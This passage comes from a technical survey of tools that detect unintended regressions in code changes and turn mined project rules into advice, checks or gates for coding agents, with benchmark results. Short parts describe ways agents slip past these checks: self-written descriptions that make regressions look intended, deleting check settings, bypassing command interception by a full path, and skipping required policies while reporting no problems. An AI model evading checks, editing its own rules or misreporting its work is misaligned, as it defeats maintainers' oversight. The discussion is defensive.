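The simplest remedy is re-mining, or inferring the rules again after the project accepts a change. This stops an outdated rule from raising false alarms about later changes, but the change that made the rule outdated still triggers one. Re-mining can also hide mistakes. If reviewers overlook the accidental removal of the discount cap, re-mining will drop the rule, and later checks will no longer report the problem.

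A project can instead use the tests that developers update along with their code. Pastore, Mariani and colleagues (2014), in *Verification-Aided Regression Testing*, built a tool called VART that does this for programs in C:

1. VART runs the old tests on the old version, and Daikon infers conditions in and around the functions that the change affects.
2. A bounded model checker tries to prove each condition for the old version. VART keeps only the proved ones.
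3. VART runs the updated tests on the new version. If a passing test violates a condition, VART assumes that the developers meant to end it and discards it.
4. The model checker looks for violations of the remaining conditions in the new version, and VART reports each one with an example of a run that causes it.

Pastore and colleagues illustrate this with an online shop. One function returns 1 if a product is available and 0 if it isn't, and a second function adds up these values to count the available products. A developer changes the first function to return −1 for products no longer in the catalogue, and adds a test that expects −1. VART discards the condition that this function returns 0 or 1, because the new test contradicts it. But it keeps the condition that the total is never negative, because no test passes such a product to the second function. The model checker then finds that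 the total can become negative, which is an unintended effect of the developer's change.

In one experiment, Pastore and colleagues tested VART on six regressions that the existing tests had missed, most of which they had planted. VART found five of them and raised one false alarm, which came from a real change in behaviour that the updated tests had not covered well. In another experiment, with 11 planted faults in the search program Grep, VART raised no false alarms. It found 5 of the faults when used with a small test suite that found only 3 on its own, but with a thorough suite it found no more than the tests did.

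VART achieves this by discarding most of Daikon's conditions. In the Grep experiment, it discarded an average of 97% of them, including some that may have been useful. The third step can also discard too much. A new test with a 60% discount would remove the rule percent ≤ 50 completely, and until the next round of mining, no rule would forbid a discount of 300%.

A project's history can show that developers are already phasing out a practice, and both CommitAtlas and RepoNorm use this evidence. But the first commit that allows a discount above 50%, for example, has no precedent, so earlier commits don't show whether it is a regression or an intended change.

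Finally, a person with authority over the project could issue a waiver, a record that a particular rule no longer applies. VART has a similar mechanism. When it reports a change that was intended, the developer can add a test that violates the old condition, and VART will discard that condition.

A waiver is the most direct evidence of intent, but one decision may affect many mined rules. In two of Pastore and colleagues' cases, a single fault violated 57 conditions, though these involved only six variables at two places in the program. If the change had been intended, the developer would hardly have wanted to waive them one by one. It would be more practical to waive a described behaviour, such as the discount cap, and let a tool find the conditions that depend on it.

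### Testora: the pull request as a statement of intent

Developers usually explain their changes anyway, so a tool can compare the new behaviour with their explanation. Pradel's tool Testora uses the title, description, commit messages and discussion of a pull request as its oracle. It works in three steps:

1. A language model writes up to 40 short programs that use the changed code, covering both ordinary uses and unusual ones.
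2. Testora runs each program on the old and new versions and compares the outputs. It ignores programs that fail on both versions, and repeats the runs to rule out random differences.
3. For each remaining difference, the model answers five questions. Is it noteworthy? Could it be due to randomness? Does the program use only public functions? Are its inputs legal? Does the difference match what the developer intended?

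Testora reports the difference only if all five answers suggest a real and unintended change.

Testora reached opposite conclusions about changed results in two SciPy pull requests. One was meant to let an entropy function accept more types of array, but it also changed the result for the same list of numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Nothing in the description suggested that the calculation should change, so Testora reported a regression, which SciPy's developers later confirmed and fixed. The other was meant to make a function more precise, and it changed a result in about the fifteenth decimal place. Testora classified this change as intended.

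Of the 164 labelled differences, 25 were unintended. Testora recognised 60% of these, and 58% of the differences it classified as unintended really were. When Pradel asked the model only whether a difference was intended, recall was 91% but precision was 24%. The other four questions, which are not about what the developer wanted, therefore removed many false alarms but also about a third of the correct warnings. These results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a current model might do better.

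In a wider search, Testora found 30 pull requests with unintended changes. Nineteen had introduced a regression, and the other 11 had fixed a bug by accident. One change to pandas, a data analysis library, was meant only to make an operation faster, but it also stopped the operation from failing on tables with missing values. The developers would presumably want to keep that fix. If a pull request's description doesn't mention a change in behavior, that is therefore a reason to ask about the change, but not proof that it is unwelcome.

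### PatchGuru: assertions about both versions

Testora can't detect a change that fails to do what its author promised if the old and new versions behave the same. *PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a language model turn the developer's intent into assertions, which are conditions a program can check. The tool puts the old and new versions of a function into one program so that an assertion can refer to both. The assertions cover behaviour that should stay the same, behaviour that should change, and behaviour that is entirely new.

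Marshmallow, a library that converts and validates data, provides an example. A pull request was meant to make its check for web addresses accept file addresses too. The description mentioned only that host names were optional, but it linked to an issue that explained the problem: the library rejected addresses such as file:///var/storage/somefile.zip. PatchGuru reads linked issues, and the model produced these assertions:

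- Both versions accept an ordinary valid address.
- Both versions reject an invalid address.
- The old version rejects a file address without a host name, and the new version accepts it.

PatchGuru then had the model extend the assertions to less obvious inputs, including an address that began with FILE in capitals. The new version rejected this address, which revealed a bug. The old version had rejected it too, so Testora would have detected no difference.

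When an assertion fails, the model reviews the failure and decides whether the code or the assertion is wrong. This review appears to remove most false warnings. On 400 pull requests, PatchGuru gave 39 warnings, of which 24 were correct. Without the review it gave 195, of which Le-Cong and colleagues estimate about 25 were correct. Testora, using the same model on the same pull requests, gave 22 warnings, of which 7 were correct.

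The researchers counted a PatchGuru warning as correct if the code did not match the stated intent. By that standard, 24 of the 39 warnings were correct, but in 7 of those cases the code was fine and the description was wrong. The other 17 warnings (44% of the 39) were useful for a project that only wants to stop faulty code. Twelve of those 17 bugs were still in the projects when PatchGuru found them, and the maintainers confirmed all 12.

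Of the 15 false alarms, eight came from unrealistic inputs, such as values that no caller would ever pass to the function, and only three came from wrong assertions about what the developer wanted. A better statement of intent would therefore not have prevented most of them. Rules mined from the function's callers might have, because they could show which inputs occur.

### ORION: separate lists of preserved and changed behaviour

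PatchGuru handles only changes to a single function. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes ORION, which can handle changes to several functions. A language model first summarises the purpose of the pull request, including any break with older behaviour that the developer announces. An ordinary program identifies the changed functions and looks for known risks, such as a removed parameter or a new default value. The model then writes a record for each important function, with separate lists named `preserved_behavior` and `changed_behavior`.

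Fu and colleagues illustrate the lists with yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos. Some posts on the membership site Patreon contain videos from Vimeo, and the program failed when the link to the video was no longer valid. A developer added a check that tests the link first. The two lists for this change were, in substance:

- Preserved: posts with a working Vimeo video download as before.
- Changed: posts with an invalid Vimeo link now succeed by using the post's own file instead.

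The developer's check mistakenly passed the link in a special format to a function that expected an ordinary web address, so even working links failed. Tests based only on the purpose of the change would probably have tried invalid links. The first list led ORION to test a working link, and the test passed on the old version but failed on the new one.

ORION runs each test on both versions and settles clear cases with fixed rules. For instance, identical results count as clean. Otherwise, a language model answers five yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the behaviour differs at all. The others ask whether there is:

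- a new failure that the list of changed behaviour doesn't cover
- a difference in errors that violates the list of preserved behaviour
- a difference in results or printed output that violates the list of preserved behaviour
- a large slowdown that nobody intended.

ORION reports a regression if the answers to the first question and at least one of the others are yes. One test that meets this condition is enough to flag the whole pull request.

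Suppose the shop's owner asks for discounts of up to 70%, and the agent removes the cap altogether. The lists might state that discounts from 0% to 50% give the same results as before, and that discounts from 51% to 70% now give a price instead of an error. ORION could then classify three possible differences as follows:

| Difference in the new version | Where it stands in the lists | Result |
|---|---|---|
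| A 60% discount gives a price instead of an error | Changed behaviour | Clean |
| A 20% discount gives a different price | Violates preserved behaviour | Regression |
| An 80% discount gives a price instead of an error | In neither list | Clean, if the model applies the questions literally |

The last result is wrong because the owner allowed discounts only up to 70%. An error has disappeared, which is not a new failure, and the preserved list doesn't include discounts above 70%. ORION's model writes both lists from the pull request and the code, so it can easily leave out something that neither makes obvious. If a rule miner had reported the cap, the model could have limited the exception to what the owner requested and preserved the error above 70%. Fu and colleagues did not test ORION with mined rules.

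### Results on a benchmark and in the field

To test ORION, Fu and colleagues collected 154 pull requests from Python projects. Half had introduced a regression, according to the projects' own developers. The other half appeared clean, since no later bug fix had touched the same lines within a year and two researchers found no sign of a regression. The researchers also tested Testora, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and a plain request to a language model. The counts in this table follow from the precision and recall they report:

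| Method | Regressions flagged, of 77 | Clean requests flagged, of 77 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 49 | 34 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Claude Code | 32 | 13 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Testora | 18 | 16 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Codex | 14 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Plain request | 14 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.18 |

ORION, Testora and the plain request used DeepSeek-V3.2, while Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 5. ORION flagged the most regressions, but it also flagged 44% of the clean pull requests, compared with 17% for Claude Code. Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

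ORION's recall is also somewhat overstated. Two of the researchers compared its evidence with the developers' reports and found that it concerned the same regression in only 38 of the 49 cases. In the other 11, ORION had flagged the right pull request for an apparently unrelated reason. The other methods had the same problem, and Testora's evidence matched in only 6 of its 18 cases.

The list of changed behaviour was more reliable than the list of preserved behaviour. Of the 22 pull requests that ORION flagged on the basis of changed behaviour alone, 18 contained a regression, compared with 31 of the 61 where preserved behaviour was involved. It may be harder to say what a change must leave alone than what it should achieve, and mined rules are meant to help identify what must be left alone.

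Fu and colleagues also removed parts of ORION to measure their effect. Without the lists to guide the tests, recall fell from 0.64 to 0.26. But when they used the lists to write tests and hid only the lists and the developer's intent from the model that made the final judgement, recall fell only to 0.61 and precision hardly changed. These differences are smaller than ORION's variation from run to run. The lists therefore seem to help mainly by showing what to test. The model may already be able to infer enough about what should happen from the tests.

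In a field trial, the researchers ran ORION on 1,459 recently merged pull requests from four Python projects. It gave 28 warnings. Nine no longer applied because later changes had removed the behaviour. The researchers judged 9 of the remaining 19 to be real bugs, and maintainers have confirmed 8. One of these bugs was in NetworkX, a network analysis library, where a function that matches the points of two networks had begun to return its matches in reverse.

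If ORION had flagged 44% of these pull requests, as it did with the clean ones in the benchmark, it would have given more than 600 warnings instead of 28. Fu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Until somebody does, a project can't use either rate to predict how many false alarms it would get. The trial also doesn't show how many regressions ORION missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

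### Asking the person who made the change

Engineers at Meta settle doubtful cases by asking. Harman and colleagues distinguish hardening tests, which pass on the current code and protect it against future mistakes, from catching tests, which fail on a proposed change and may reveal a mistake in it. A project can keep a hardening test, but it no longer needs a catching test once someone has dealt with the failure.

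*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company generates catching tests for risky changes. A language model infers the purpose of a change from its code, title and summary, and lists ways an attempt to achieve that purpose could go wrong. For each risk, it adds the corresponding fault to a copy of the old code, then writes a test that passes on the old code and fails on the faulty copy. If this test also fails on the engineer's change, the change may contain a similar fault.

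The method produced at least one such failure for 7.9% of the changes it tested. A simpler method, which treated the change as the fault and ignored its purpose, did so for 4.0%. Most failures were still false alarms, so language models and fixed rules ranked them, and people reviewed the most promising ones. Some of the rules depend on intent. For example, any change in behaviour is suspicious if an engineer only meant to reorganise code or remove unused parts.

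The reviewers then contacted 41 engineers. At first they described the difference without showing the test and asked whether it was expected, typically whether an expression that used to be true should now be false. Eight engineers confirmed a bug, and Becker and colleagues concluded that four of these bugs would have caused serious failures. The engineers who had intended the change took at most a few minutes to say so.

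A success rate of one in five is tolerable if each warning is a short question, but it would be poor if each took an hour to investigate. Becker and colleagues therefore prefer differences that are easy to describe. They note that an engineer needs far longer to decide whether a new order of items in a large data structure is intended than to judge a simple difference. Many of Daikon's conditions would make good questions by this standard. For example, an engineer can understand "discounts never exceeded 50% before, and now they can" in seconds.

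The 41 cases came from changes that Meta had already classed as risky, and people selected them from a much larger number of failures. The success rate would probably be lower if the system sent its questions automatically. Becker and colleagues can't say how many bugs it missed.

### When the agent writes the description

All these methods depend on someone other than the tool knowing what the change was for. Harman and colleagues let the pull request's author, who may be a machine, decide whether a test failure matters. This is a problem if the author is the coding agent whose work needs checking.

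Suppose the owner asks an agent to simplify the discount function. The agent removes the cap and writes in its description that the function "now supports discounts of any size". Testora would find that a 60% discount no longer causes an error, compare this with the description, and probably classify the change as intended. But the description only repeats what the agent did, so it would match the code even if the owner had never wanted larger discounts.

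*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) points out that agents write such descriptions without human oversight. The descriptions are usually accurate. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared descriptions with the edits they describe and found an average similarity of 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people on one measure. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people and found agents only slightly worse at summarising a whole pull request (0.86 against 0.88). However, this accuracy doesn't help to identify regressions, because an accurate description of a regression makes it look intended.

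The same applies to tests. VART discards a condition if a passing test contradicts it, on the assumption that a developer wrote the test deliberately. An agent that removes the cap and adds a test with a 60% discount would retire the rule on its own, even if it did not intend to evade the check.

An agent's description is still useful in one direction. If the behaviour changes in a way that the description doesn't mention, the agent may not have noticed, and a warning is justified. If the description does mention the difference, that shows only that the agent knew about it. To establish that the change was intended, a check needs a record that doesn't depend on the agent's own account:

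| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The request that a person gave the agent | The purpose of the change and any stated limits | It rarely lists what must stay the same |
| An issue that a person wrote before the work began | The problem, and sometimes the exact behaviour wanted | It may describe a symptom without choosing a remedy |
| Tests that a person wrote or approved for the change | Exact results for particular inputs | They cover only those inputs |
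| A maintainer's comment or waiver | That the project accepts a particular difference | Somebody has to notice the difference first |
| A person's answer to a direct question | Whether this difference is wanted | It takes somebody's time |

The tools already have access to some of these records. PatchGuru reads linked issues, and Testora reads pull request discussions. They would mainly need to check who wrote each text and ignore an agent's statement that its own change was intended. This may not be simple, because agents can also write issues and review comments, sometimes under a person's account.

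A maintainer's approval of a whole pull request is weaker evidence that a difference was intended than a comment on that particular difference. Maintainers had merged all 400 pull requests in Le-Cong and colleagues' trial, including those with bugs they later confirmed. They had approved those changes without noticing all their effects.

The original request is probably the best starting point, because it exists before the agent writes any code. If the owner asked for discounts of up to 70%, a check could accept a 60% discount and report an 80% one, whatever the agent wrote in its description of the change. If the owner asked only for simpler code, the old cap would still apply, and removing it could require the owner's approval.

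## Turning a mined rule into advice, a check or a gate

Once a miner has reported a rule, the project has to decide what happens when an agent breaks it. A guardrail can have three strengths:

- Advice is text that the agent reads. Nothing happens if the agent ignores it.
- A check is a program that examines the agent's work and reports a breach. The agent has to respond by changing its code or explaining why the rule doesn't apply.
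- A gate prevents the agent from finishing, committing or merging until the breach is gone or a person grants an exception.

Gillen points out in *From prompt rules to failing tests* that blocking a change doesn't repair it. A failed test on a pull request helps an agent only if another program sends the error back and lets the agent try again.

### How many errors each strength can bear

Wrong advice does no harm if the agent ignores it. A wrong check causes at least one retry, because the agent has to read the warning and look into it. A wrong gate stops correct work until a person steps in.

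Suppose that 40 rules apply to a change, and that each gives a false alarm on a share f of acceptable changes. If the alarms are independent, the share of acceptable changes with at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)^40:

| False alarms per rule | Acceptable changes with at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 1% |

If each rule raised a false alarm on one acceptable change in 100, checks would cause an unnecessary retry on a third of acceptable changes, which many projects could tolerate. The same rules used as gates would block those changes. To block only 1% of acceptable changes, each gate could be wrong about at most one in 4,000. Mined rules can fall far short of this standard. In the earlier calculation, rules with 86% precision raised false alarms on 71% of acceptable changes.

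A project could avoid these drawbacks by using only advice. Gillen's few hundred sessions with five models suggested that current models follow most clearly stated rules, although Gillen had expected to show that agents forget them. Gillen still recommends checks for important rules, partly because the sessions that broke a rule passed every functional test and ended with a summary that reported no problems. Instructions that worked with a current model also failed almost every time with the previous generation.

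Developers may not know whether a rule they write acts as advice, a check or a gate. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, compared the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with the controls built into the coding agent Claude Code. A built-in control can block the command in "Never run npm publish", but none can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls recognise commands and file paths and can't read a commit for secrets. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules that Yan's method found had a matching control, depending on how exact the match had to be. Extra code could enforce some of the others, but the rules look alike in the file whether or not anything can enforce them.

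### From written instructions to executable checks

*ContextCov* describes a system that writes such code automatically from a file like AGENTS.md:

1. It splits the file into single instructions and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only.
2. A language model rewrites each instruction as a complete statement and decides whether it concerns commands, source code, the project's structure or a design principle that requires judgement.
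3. For a design principle, a coding agent writes guidelines for a language model that will act as judge. For any other rule, it writes a Python program and tries it out on the repository.
4. The system saves the results in a file where developers can read, edit or disable each one.
5. While an agent works, the system runs the checks and sends it any errors.

The instructions for Microsoft's editor VS Code, for instance, forbid the command `npm run compile`. ContextCov places a small program, also called npm, ahead of the real one, so the substitute receives the command first and can refuse it. Another instruction forbids components from using each other's storage keys. Detecting a violation of this rule requires judgement, so ContextCov only warns.

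ContextCov interprets ambiguous instructions strictly. Given "Use pnpm", it blocks three competing tools everywhere, even if whoever wrote the instruction had only one folder in mind. The paper argues that developers can correct a false alarm by clarifying the instruction, but won't notice a missed violation.

ContextCov's evaluation used 300 tasks from 12 Python projects. The tasks predate AGENTS.md files, so a language model wrote these files from the projects' contribution guides, settings and automated workflows. ContextCov produced 788 checks, which reported 5,435 violations in the existing code. People examined 384 of these violations and judged 83% correct. If that rate holds, the projects broke their own rules in about 4,500 places, and a gate that examined whole repositories would block everyone's changes. ContextCov can avoid this by checking only the lines a change affects.

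The researchers then compared agents that had only the instructions with agents that also received up to five rounds of feedback:

| | Instructions only | Feedback from a language model | Feedback from ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches without violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |

The figures for violations favour ContextCov, because the checks that guided its agents also scored their patches. The 50.3% is also doubtful, because the paper gives the same count, 151 of 300, for patches rated clean by the language model that gave the feedback. The two measures may have been mixed up.

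The number of tasks solved is better evidence because it comes from the benchmark's own tests. Agents with ContextCov solved 22 tasks that agents with only the instructions failed, and failed 9 that the instructions-only agents solved. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. The gain came mostly from Django and the mathematics library SymPy. In Pylint, the project with the most checks (135), the number of solved tasks fell from 3 of 6 to none. Six tasks are too few to show that the checks caused the drop, but a project should watch for a similar one.

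All of these rules came from text and settings that the projects already had. Joining ContextCov to a miner would add the miner's errors to ContextCov's, and the evaluation doesn't measure how well the combination works. Strict interpretation is also harder to justify for a rule inferred from commits, because it has no author who can explain what it meant if it blocks too much, as the author of "Use pnpm" could.

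### What projects write for their agents

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 repositories with the most stars. Language models divided the files into 341,852 statements, and on average just over half of a repository's statements were rules. A third of the repositories' instructions showed signs of a generator, shared text or an AI-assisted first version, so people may not have written all of the rules by hand.

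This table gives some common rules from the census and an assessment of what a miner could find in the project's history:

| Rule | How common | Trace in the history |
|---|---|---|
| Begin commit messages with a standard label such as "fix" | 37% of files with rules on commit messages | Strong, because every message shows whether people do it |
| Describe how you tested a pull request | 27% of files with rules on pull-request descriptions | Strong, in accepted descriptions |
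| Add a test when you fix a bug | 14% of files with rules on writing tests | Good, unless people often forget |
| Don't skip, weaken or delete tests | 5% of files with rules on writing tests | Weak, mainly in reviewers' objections |
| Don't credit AI in commit messages | 7% of files with rules on commit messages | Weak, because the credit is also missing if nobody used AI |
| Verify your work before you call it finished | 50% of repositories | Almost none, because running tests on one's own computer leaves no record |

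A miner can therefore find rules about what an accepted change contains much more easily than prohibitions or rules about how to work. This gap is serious because 79% of repositories had rules about the agent's own behaviour. Recordings of agents' sessions might provide evidence for these rules, but a history of human commits can provide very little.

Mining could also improve the rules people have already written. According to Zarzycki, 74% of instructions give no reason. A miner could look for the review comment or bug report that led to a rule, because knowing the reason would help an agent recognise an exception.

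The census's percentages for particular rules are approximate. Zarzycki classified 60 statements without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on the subject area of only 43% to 50% of the statements.

### Guards learned from smart-contract transactions

Some systems have enforced mined rules directly. One of them, Trace2Inv, protects smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that often control large sums of money. People use a contract by sending it transactions, and the blockchain can cancel a whole transaction if a condition in the contract fails. The blockchain also keeps a public record of past transactions that a tool can mine for rules.

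*Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) collects 23 templates for such conditions, mostly from security audits and earlier research. The paper's tool, Trace2Inv, learns the details from 70% of a contract's past transactions. For a limit on an amount, it generally uses the highest or lowest value in those transactions. It drops a yes-or-no condition if any of them breaks it.

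In 2020, for example, an attack on the investment service Harvest Finance caused a loss of about $33.8 million. It was the first transaction in which another contract, rather than a user's account, called the withdrawal function. A guard against such calls would have stopped the attack without blocking any earlier transaction.

Chen and colleagues tested the guards on 27 attacks and on the remaining 30% of past transactions:

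| Guard | Attacks blocked, of 27 | Normal transactions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the computing budget sent with a call | 18 | 2.4% |
| Limit on values that affect payments | 18 | 1.6% |
| Only users' accounts may call | 15 | 0.2% |
| Combination that blocks the most attacks | 23 | 3.99% |
| Best combination with under 1% false alarms | 20 | 0.28% |

The paper's summary mentions 23 attacks and 0.28% together, but they belong to different combinations. Chen and colleagues also used the same attacks to choose the combinations and to test them, so new attacks might get through more often. Attackers could also have avoided the computing-budget limit in 17 of 18 cases by changing their code slightly, but no such change would have defeated the guard that admits only users' accounts.

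Limits on changing quantities caused the most false alarms. Guards on prices from outside sources blocked an average of 22.3% of normal transactions, because prices moved out of the range that Trace2Inv had learned. The number of rules also mattered. InvCon+, a more general miner, produced an average of 2,054 conditions per contract. Enforcing them all would have stopped 3 of the attacks but also 73.55% of normal transactions. Trace2Inv's low-alarm combination used about 12 conditions per contract.

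Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) report worse results for mining in *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*. They wrote conditions by hand that would have stopped 28 past attacks, then checked whether three automatic tools, including InvCon+, could find them. Together the tools found 2. The researchers counted only exact matches, although a different condition might also have stopped an attack. They didn't test Trace2Inv.

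### Repairs in running software

ClearView uses mined conditions to repair programs while they run. In a trial reported in *Automatically patching errors in deployed software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009), a hired team attacked the Firefox browser with ten different exploits. ClearView blocked them all, and for seven it found a repair that let the browser keep working.

ClearView uses Daikon to learn conditions from normal runs, but doesn't enforce them straight away. A separate monitor stops the program when it detects a forbidden memory write or a jump to unauthorised code. ClearView then checks the conditions near the failure, selects those that always hold in normal runs but fail shortly before the monitor's alarm, and tries repairs that make them true again. If the program still fails or crashes with a repair in place, ClearView looks for a better one.

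One exploit made Firefox calculate a negative length for a piece of text. ClearView had learned that this length was always at least 1, so it changed the negative number to 1. The developers' fix rejected only negative lengths, which suggests the learned limit was stricter than necessary. But the attackers found no legitimate page that the repaired browser mishandled.

Perkins and colleagues trained ClearView on only twelve web pages, so many of its conditions were probably accidental. These conditions did little harm because ClearView enforced one only after an independent monitor had connected it to a failure. A project could likewise start each mined rule as advice and strengthen it once a breach has caused a confirmed bug, though this lets the first such bug through.

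### Why narrow programs suit enforcement

Trace2Inv and ClearView both enforced conditions on a program whose code stayed the same. A coding agent's task is to change the program, so the user may have asked for a change that breaks a rule. A smart contract can also respond to a violation by cancelling one transaction, and the sender can often split a large payment and try again, but if a gate stops a code change, somebody has to investigate.

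Heavily used programs also provide enough data to test a gate before anyone relies on it. Bobadilla and colleagues reran past transactions with their new conditions in place, and for one contract, the new condition affected none of 43,951 transactions. If a rule causes no false alarms in n independent cases, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or less than 1 in 14,000 here.

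A project can test a rule on its accepted commits in the same way. But to show that a gate wrongly blocks fewer than one change in 4,000, it would need about 12,000 relevant commits without a false alarm. Most mined rules have far fewer. ROSE's rule about Eclipse's user preferences, for instance, came from 11 commits.

Some rules in an ordinary project meet these conditions. A required format for commit messages applies to every commit, seldom conflicts with the purpose of a change, and is easy to check exactly. Rules like this are the best candidates for gates.

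### What to record with each rule

A mined rule needs more than its text if people are to maintain it. For tiktoken's repair of surrogate codes, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | Repair surrogate codes before passing text to the encoder |
| Scope | Every public method that encodes text, including new ones |
| Strength | Check |
| Evidence | The changelog for version 0.3.3, the comment in the existing method and the tests for surrogates |
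| Owner | The maintainer responsible for the encoder |
| Review date | In six months, or when the encoder changes |

How strictly a rule is enforced should depend on the evidence for it. One review comment or a pattern in the code is enough for advice, if the agent can see the source and judge it. A check should have support in the current code or documentation and raise few alarms on accepted commits. A gate needs a maintainer's decision, an exact test, a long record without false alarms and a quick way to get an exception.

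The evidence lets an agent or reviewer find out whether the original reason still applies. The owner can answer questions and grant exceptions. The study at GA technologies found that people rarely remove rules on their own initiative, so a review date matters. If nobody renews a check or gate by that date, it could become advice again.

The project should keep the rules where the agent can't change them. Gillen warns that an agent with command-line access can delete a check's settings. Agents already edit their own instruction files. In Zarzycki's census, 42% of the repositories with such files had at least one commit to them that carried an AI tool's mark. An agent could also bypass ContextCov's command interception by using the full path to the real program, since the interception is meant to catch mistakes rather than deliberate evasion.

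A safer arrangement is to run the final gate on a separate server, with rules from a protected copy of the project. The agent can still run the same checks on its own machine for quick feedback. It can also propose corrections to the rules, which the owner can accept or reject.

### Human approval

The main reason to have a person approve each rule is that only the project's maintainers can decide what the project requires. Mining can show that contributors always do something, but not that they have to. Approval also helps stop agents' own habits from becoming rules, which is a growing risk as agents write more of the history being mined.

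But approving rules takes a lot of time. RepoNorm accepted an average of 142 norms per project version, and its larger set had 448. At five minutes each, a maintainer would need about 12 hours for the smaller set and 37 for the larger one. People in a hurry might approve rules without checking them carefully.

Careful people also make mistakes. In Bobadilla and colleagues' study, two researchers independently spent up to eight hours on each condition, and a third settled disagreements. Even so, 5 of the 28 conditions blocked all or part of 924 legitimate transactions and changed the stored results of another 45. One condition would have stopped a program that legitimately called a function on a schedule, because it allowed only the governing account to call that function. The researchers discovered this only by replaying old transactions.

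It therefore makes sense to require approval for every gate but not for every piece of advice. Gates should be few, and mistakes in them are serious. Before approving one, the maintainer should see which accepted commits it would have blocked. Advice can take effect without individual approval if it comes with its evidence and expires on its review date. Checks could also take effect this way if the agent can dismiss a warning by giving a reason. The owner could then read those reasons before deciding whether to keep the rule.

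## Whether agents do better with mined rules

Rules from a project's history can improve an agent's work only if the agent would otherwise break them. Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how often agents break such rules, and in all three, patches that pass the tests contain many breaches. When researchers gave agents the rules, the number of breaches fell, but most remained.

### How often agents break a project's rules

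Yu and colleagues used DesignHunter's constraints to build a benchmark called SWE-Shield. It contains 495 issues, with an average of 3.6 design constraints each. The issues come from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and SWE-bench Pro, which has larger and harder tasks. Three language models vote on whether a patch satisfies a constraint, violates it, or does nothing the constraint applies to.

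On the issues from SWE-bench Verified, three agents passed the tests 70% to 77% of the time, but only 33% to 43% of their patches satisfied every applicable constraint. On the harder issues, the pass rates of four models in the same harness ranged from 13% to 43%, while the share of patches that satisfied the constraints varied less, from 39% to 50%.

Patches that passed the tests were hardly more likely to satisfy the constraints than patches that failed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the harder issues, 53% of passing patches satisfied the constraints, compared with 48% of failing ones. None of the seven combinations of agent and model showed a statistically significant link between passing the tests and satisfying the constraints.

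These figures make agents look somewhat worse than they are, because one broken constraint fails a whole patch. If an agent satisfied each constraint 80% of the time and 3.6 applied, about 45% of its patches would satisfy them all. Yu and colleagues noticed that some patches accepted by the projects' own developers also break constraints, but they don't report how many, so there is no human score for comparison.

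The four models broke overlapping sets of constraints. Together they broke 377 different constraints. All four broke 35 of these, and each model broke at most 48 that no other model did. A list of only the constraints that every model breaks would therefore leave out most of those that agents break.

*SWE-Gate*, by Xin He and colleagues, uses tests instead of model judges. It has 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects, and each task combines a planted bug with a requirement based on a real review comment. In one task, a data library silently accepts a data type it doesn't support. One test checks that the repaired library raises an error, and another checks that the error message names the unsupported type. For every task, the researchers made sure that a natural repair could fix the bug but fail the test for the requirement, which excludes requirements that any sensible repair would meet.

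Four models attempted these tasks without knowing the requirement, and 346 of the 706 patches that repaired the bug (49%) broke it. A stronger model was not much better at guessing the requirement. GPT-5.5 broke it in 45% of its successful repairs, compared with 46% for the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The third benchmark, SWE-CC, uses the 823 written policies that *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* collected from twelve projects. Agents had to fix an issue, make commits and write the pull request text. They were given the web address of the project's contribution documents and told to read them before starting. On average, they broke 43% of the policies that applied. This figure is inexact because 64% of the automated checks only approximate the policy they test.

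In tasks that the agents solved, half of the breaches were in how they worked, such as committing a change without first running the test suite. A gate that checks only the finished patch can't detect these. Despite the instruction, the agents tried to fetch the policy documents in only 29% of runs and obtained any policy text in 13%.

### What changes when agents know the rule

Xin He and colleagues also ran every task with the requirement added to the agent's instructions:

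| Model | Repaired the bug, without / with the requirement | Repaired it and met the requirement, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% / 74.9% | 41.3% / 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% / 61.7% | 36.3% / 39.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.0% / 66.7% | 38.0% / 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% / 9.2% | 3.3% / 4.3% |

When models knew the requirement, they all more often both repaired the bug and met the requirement, but they repaired fewer bugs overall. The researchers suggest that an extra requirement makes the task harder and may steer an agent away from a simple repair that would have worked. GPT-5.5's repair rate barely fell, whereas GPT-5.4-mini's fell ten points while its rate of complete successes rose three. Each model attempted each task only once under each condition, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

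Even when their instructions included the requirement, agents broke it in 34% of the patches that fixed the bug. The three stronger models had particular trouble with requirements that extend beyond the reported failure, meeting them in only 46% to 63% of successful repairs. Tiktoken's rule for repairing surrogate codes is one example, because it also applies to encoding methods that haven't been written yet.

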